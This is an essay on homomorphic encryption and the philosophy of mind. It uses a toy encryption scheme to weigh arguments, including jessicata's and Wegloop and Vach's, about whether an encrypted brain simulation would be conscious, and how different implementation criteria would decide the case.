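Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it, so that the result is itself encrypted. In a toy version, the key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, we choose two random whole numbers, q and r, keep r small, and calculate

c = pq + 2r + m.

To decrypt c, we divide it by p and keep the remainder, which is 2r + m. We then divide that by 2, and the remainder is m. Here is an example with p = 101:

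| Step | Number | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 1, with q = 7 and r = 3 | 714 | 7 | 1 |
| Encrypt 0, with q = 5 and r = 2 | 509 | 4 | 0 |
| Add the two numbers | 1,223 | 11 | 1 |
| Multiply the two numbers | 363,426 | 28 | 0 |

Adding the encrypted numbers gives the XOR of the two bits, because a sum of two remainders is odd only if exactly one of them is odd. Multiplying gives AND, because a product is odd only if both remainders are. Adding 1 to an encrypted number flips its bit. We can build any logic circuit from these operations, and whoever carries them out doesn't need to know p.

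The toy scheme soon fails because the remainders grow. If we multiply 714 by itself twice, the remainder should be 7 × 7 × 7 = 343. This is larger than 101, so dividing by 101 leaves 40, which decrypts to 0 although 1 AND 1 AND 1 is 1. A larger key only postpones the problem. Craig Gentry solved it in 2009 with a technique called bootstrapping, in which the computer runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. The result is a new encryption of the same bit with a small remainder. *Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials* (Mui, 2025) explains one way to do this. The computer can only add and multiply encrypted numbers, so it approximates the remainder step with a sine function, written as a sum of powers.

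Anyone could find 101 by trying every odd number, so real schemes must be harder to break. The usual ones rely on the difficulty of recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. Nobody has proved that this is hard, and Aaronson has pointed out that a fast quantum method for it would break fully homomorphic encryption. *Representation biases* (2025) also describes the schemes as generally too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason brains and neural networks use more transparent codes.

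### A key in another galaxy

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker in which we homomorphically encrypt a simulation of your brain and hide the only decryption key in another galaxy. Would the computation still produce your consciousness?

Resch (2017) asked on a mailing list how an encrypted mind could access its own mental states without the key. The toy scheme suggests that one part of the mind can respond to another without the key, just as we combined 714 and 509 correctly without using p.

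In October 2025, jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argued that an encrypted mind would probably be conscious even if nobody had the key. She assumes that the physical state of the world settles which mental states exist, that a digital computer running a program can be conscious, and that some homomorphic encryption is secure against any physically possible computer. Her argument then has three main steps:

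1. We encrypt a conscious simulation and keep the key beside the computer. Since we can decrypt the results whenever we like, the encryption is just another layer of software. Suppose a company encrypted its simulated workers in order to get their work without any experience of working. The workers might write papers about consciousness, and it would be strange if encryption removed their experiences but left the papers unchanged.
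2. We move the key one centimeter away, and keep going until it is a light-year away. If the mind lost consciousness at some point, we could apparently restore it by moving the key back a centimeter.
3. We destroy the distant key. An event a light-year away shouldn't affect whether someone here is conscious now. Someone might also guess the key later, and it is hard to believe that the guess would restore consciousness.

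She also lists ways to reject each assumption and step:

| Claim | Way to reject it |
|---|---|
| Physical states settle mental states | Hold that minds also depend on something outside physics |
| Digital computers can be conscious | Require living matter, or something in brains that no computer can simulate |
| Secure homomorphic encryption is possible | Hold that physics allows enough computing power to break any scheme |
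| The encrypted mind is conscious with the key nearby | Allow digital minds, but only with a less roundabout implementation |
| Moving the key makes no difference | Accept that consciousness stops at some distance, or fades gradually |
| Destroying the key makes no difference | Accept that distant events can affect consciousness here |

Aaronson himself suggested a reason to reject the second claim. He speculated that a conscious system might have to keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into permanent large-scale records, as brains may do. An encrypted simulation might then not be conscious, because those fluctuations wouldn't be encrypted. This requirement would also rule out most ordinary digital minds.

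The second and third steps are convincing, since moving or destroying the key changes nothing in the computer. The first step needs more support than the right papers coming out, because a giant lookup table could produce them too. We need to know whether the encrypted computer implements the same computation as the original, which depends on the criterion for implementation.

### Must reality be able to read the mind?

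If the encrypted mind is conscious, it knows what it is experiencing, but nobody could work this out efficiently from the physical state of the world. According to jessicata, this leaves three possibilities:

- Mind exceeds reality. Even someone who knew everything about reality, and had all its computing power, couldn't efficiently work out what the mind experiences.
- Reality has more computing power than physics. For example, our universe might be a simulation in a universe with more powerful computers.
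- Reality contains more information than physics. For instance, high-level facts about minds might exist in addition to the facts about particles.

She finds the first possibility the least intuitive. The other two imply that strict physicalism, on which physics describes everything there is, is false.

In the comments, J Bostock called the first possibility the most intuitive, seeing no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should let someone compute its contents efficiently. Bostock also wondered whether an observer could build a causal model of an encrypted brain as they would of an ordinary one. jessicata answered that searching for the right high-level description would itself be too hard. Adele Lopez suggested replacing the mind with a simulated robot that knows facts about its surroundings, and thought a preference for simple mappings would settle what the robot knows.

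A later commenter compared the mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks to someone, even if nobody could calculate this quickly. She replied that it is unclear whether a rainbow's appearance is hard to calculate in the same way, and that a similar explanation should cover both cases. She also argued that if our experiences result from a very hard computation, that computation should be happening somewhere.

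Bostock's answer seems right. If computational sufficiency is true, the experiences result from the encrypted computation, which the computer runs in a reasonable amount of time. Decrypting the mind from outside would take too long, but the mind can exist without anyone doing that. The argument therefore doesn't refute physicalism, but it shows that physical facts could determine a mind's experiences without giving us any practical way to discover them.

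### Information we have but can't use

Ordinary information theory leaves out how hard a calculation is. A general who intercepts an encrypted message may have all the information needed to work out the enemy's plans, but still be unable to do it. Xu and colleagues introduced a measure that takes this difficulty into account in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020).

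We first specify a set V of prediction methods that an observer can use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, either after seeing X or without seeing anything. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average uncertainty that any method in V achieves after seeing X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this equals the ordinary information that X provides about Y.

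In the toy scheme, suppose two fair coin tosses set the secret bit and the parity of q. An observer who can check only whether the encrypted number is odd or even has 0 bits of usable information about the secret bit, because p is odd, so an odd q makes the number's parity the opposite of the bit's. For example, 714 is even although its secret bit is 1. An observer who can divide by 101 has 1 bit of usable information.

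Decrypting a text therefore increases its usable information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. Processing data can't create information about the original message, but it can make existing information easier to use, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains. Even without encryption, a system that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information about it but little that is usable, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

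When a mind is encrypted and no key is available, the total information about its states can be complete even though practically none of it is usable. A predictive criterion has to specify whether it refers to total or usable information.

### When every message fits

Some encrypted messages reveal nothing about their contents without the key. One example is a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which is a string of random bits that is as long as the message and used only once. We encrypt the message by combining each of its bits with the corresponding bit of the pad by XOR. Suppose the encrypted message is 0110. If the pad is 0011, the original message is 0101, but if the pad is 1001, the original is 1111. Each of the sixteen possible four-bit messages has a pad that would produce 0110, so even an observer with unlimited computing power can't tell which one was encrypted.

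We could run a conscious computation C on a computer, encrypt the record of its states with a one-time pad, and destroy the pad. The encrypted record could then be decrypted into any trace of the same length, depending on the pad we chose. We could "find" C in it by choosing a suitable pad, much as Putnam chooses a mapping for his rock. The pad would have to grow with the run, like the table for the warming rock.

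The toy scheme is different because its rules limit which keys are possible. Suppose everyone knows that the key has three digits and that newly encrypted numbers leave remainders below 10 when divided by the key. 714 alone doesn't determine the message, since the key 353 would leave a remainder of 8 and give the bit 0. But dividing 509 by 353 leaves 156, so 353 can't be the key for both. The only odd three-digit number that fits both is 101. The two encrypted numbers therefore determine the key and their own messages, even if we destroy every copy of the key.

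The same is normally true of real schemes, but finding the key would take longer than anyone could wait. So destroying a one-time pad destroys information about the message, while destroying the key to a homomorphic scheme only makes the information unusable. The third step of jessicata's argument is sound for the homomorphic scheme but would fail for a one-time pad.

### One encrypted computation, two minds

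A scheme can also allow exactly two messages. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, by Wegloop and Vach (2020), uses this to argue for the opposite of jessicata's conclusion. They leave 2r out of the toy scheme, so an encrypted bit is the bit plus a multiple of the key. They admit this isn't secure, but their argument doesn't need security.

With the keys 3 and 5, four numbers are enough to encode every pair of bits:

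| Encrypted number | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the key 3 and 0 when divided by the key 5. Both remainders are correct, since 1 AND 1 is 1 and 0 AND 1 is 0. Wegloop and Vach prove that any two different prime keys allow this, although longer calculations need larger keys.

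Suppose a program simulates a person watching a video. We encrypt two videos in a single file, so that one key reveals a person asking "What is your name?" and the other reveals a cat playing with yarn. We run the encrypted program once. Decrypting the output with the first key shows someone responding to the question, and decrypting it with the second shows someone watching the cat. If a simulation has the same experience as a person who behaves the same way, this one run should produce both experiences. Wegloop and Vach conclude that simulating a person's behavior doesn't reproduce the person's experience.

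Someone could produce the same encrypted file with a random number generator, so Wegloop and Vach argue that if it mattered how the file was made, we would have no way of knowing which file produces which experience.

The contradiction arises only if a run can have only one experience. The four numbers work like Shagrir's four voltage ranges. Anyone who accepts that a system can have two minds, as Chalmers does, can say that one mind hears the question and the other sees the cat.

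Wegloop and Vach answer this reply by arguing that if a process produces every experience we can interpret it as simulating, then a shaken box of sand produces a huge number of them, because we can choose features of the sand that match a simulation's input and output. But this argument depends on allowing any interpretation, which stricter criteria forbid. Even in their own scheme, most other keys fail. For example, dividing 10 by a key of 7 leaves a remainder of 3, which isn't a bit. The argument works against tying experience to behavior under any decoding, but it doesn't show that computational sufficiency is false.

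### What each criterion implies

Suppose the payroll computer runs C under secure homomorphic encryption and no copy of the decryption key remains. Kosoy has published a verdict on a similar case for infra-Bayesian physicalism. The other verdicts here are inferences from the criteria's definitions, and the people who proposed those criteria might disagree.

| Criterion | Does the computer implement C? | Basis |
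|---|---|---|
| Strong conditionals and separate regions | Yes | Inference |
| Physical-computational equivalence | No in the toy scheme, perhaps in others | Inference |
| Dependence on outputs | No, unless perhaps the mind knows the key | Kosoy's published sketch |
| A short mapping | Yes | Inference |
| A mapping that is cheap to apply | Yes | Inference |
| A mapping that is cheap to find | No | Inference |

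**Strong conditionals and separate regions.** Chalmers's conditions are the easiest to apply. Each encrypted bit can have its own part of the memory, and replacing it with any valid encryption of the opposite bit would change the later encrypted bits as C requires. The mapping uses the key, but the key is one fixed number that works for every input and every step. The bit that determines which branch of a program to follow is also encrypted, so the computer has to calculate both branches and combine the results. This removes some idle parts, which reduces the worry about Olympia's unused machines.

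**Physical-computational equivalence.** The toy scheme fails the robust mapping account's third condition because its encrypted numbers carry more information than the bits they map to. When we multiplied 714 by 509, the remainder was 28. If the inputs' remainders were below 10, they must have been 4 and 7, so exactly one input bit was 1. But the output bit would also be 0 if both input bits were 0. A scheme that added enough fresh randomness after each step could hide this extra information almost completely, though perhaps not entirely.

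An unencrypted gate can fail in the same way. It doesn't matter how hard the decryption is, because entropy measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Anderson and Piccinini's stricter requirement for usable computers may exclude the encrypted computer, since its user must do the decryption, but they don't require usability for implementation.

**Dependence on outputs.** In a comment on Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Kosoy imagines that we simulate Alice's brain under encryption and that Alice has her own model of the world. She can't predict how her program's possible outputs would affect the encrypted computer's states, so those states are more or less random in her model. Kosoy concludes that Alice shouldn't expect to experience anything, unless perhaps she knows the key or can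 calculate it by brute force. The argument is an informal sketch, though Kosoy expects that a rigorous proof is possible.

On this view, memorizing a number could determine whether someone has experiences. We could encrypt two otherwise identical copies of Alice and give the key to only one. It's hard to see why only that copy would feel pain. Concluding that the other copy has no experiences also seems to require more than the original bridge transform, which can't rule programs out.

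**A short mapping.** Including the key in the mapping adds perhaps a few thousand bits, which is negligible compared with the length of a program for a mind. One online commenter on Aaronson's talk accepted that the encrypted mind is conscious but gave it a measure that falls exponentially with the length of the key. A 256-bit key would reduce that measure by a factor of about 10^77. But if the encrypted data determine the key, the mapping can leave it out and use the instruction "find the key that fits, then decrypt" instead. This instruction is short however long the key is, though it would take an extremely long time to carry out.

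An encrypted mind meets the criterion that the mapping takes little computation to apply, provided the mapping includes the key, because decrypting a state is far less work than running C. It also passes Aaronson's test for the chess-playing waterfall. With the key, we could encrypt a chess position, let the computer choose a move, and decrypt the move, and the computer would have done nearly all the work of choosing it.

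One criterion requires the mapping to be easy to find. The encrypted computer fails it only if we also count the work of finding the key. But then someone could make the mapping easy to find by keeping a copy of the key in a drawer, and that would apparently make the computer implement C. The second and third steps of jessicata's argument make this dependence on a distant key very implausible. The difficulty of finding a mapping measures how hard a mind is to detect, and it seems a mistake to make that difficulty part of what a mind is.

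Informational closure gives a similar result. We can predict C's next states as well from its decrypted states as from the exact encrypted numbers, so C passes. But to discover this, we would have to try the right grouping of physical states, which we could find only by breaking the encryption.

### Does failure to predict show that no mind is there?

Suppose every feasible method fails to predict anything about C from the payroll computer's memory. If a mathematician next year found a fast way to break the encryption, we could decrypt a recording of this year's states and read what the mind had been thinking. The discovery wouldn't have created those thoughts, so when only observers with limited computing power fail to predict C, the failure shows the limits of their methods.

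Two observers with access to the same physical facts may even differ completely in what they can learn from them, depending on which side of the encryption they are on. Aaronson describes a scenario by Daniel Gottesman in which Alice has some encrypted emails and a public key that lets her encrypt more data but not decrypt anything. She has her brain scanned and simulated, encrypts the simulation with the public key, and combines it with the emails. If the simulation is conscious, the simulated Alice reads the emails easily, but she can't tell anyone outside what they say without a computation that takes exponential time. Aaronson presents this as a question for the philosophy of mind, because nothing physically unusual has happened.

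The failure shows more when even unlimited computing power wouldn't help, as with the burned one-time pad. The remaining bits don't single out one message, so we have no reason to say that they contain C rather than some other computation. This still doesn't show that no mind ever existed, since C did run on the first computer.

In practice, we usually can't tell these two kinds of failure apart by looking at the encrypted data. Good encryption makes a mind, a payroll and a string of random bits look the same, so failing to find a mind in the data is almost no evidence that there isn't one.

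We might do better by reading the computer's instructions. Basic homomorphic encryption hides the data but not the circuit that processes them. If the computer were simulating a brain, a technician could recognize a model of neurons from the pattern of additions and multiplications. The technician could then have good reason to think a mind was present without knowing whether it was happy or in pain. Someone could hide the program too by encrypting it as data and running it on a circuit that can carry out any program up to a certain size. The visible instructions would then be the same whether the computer was running C or a payroll program.
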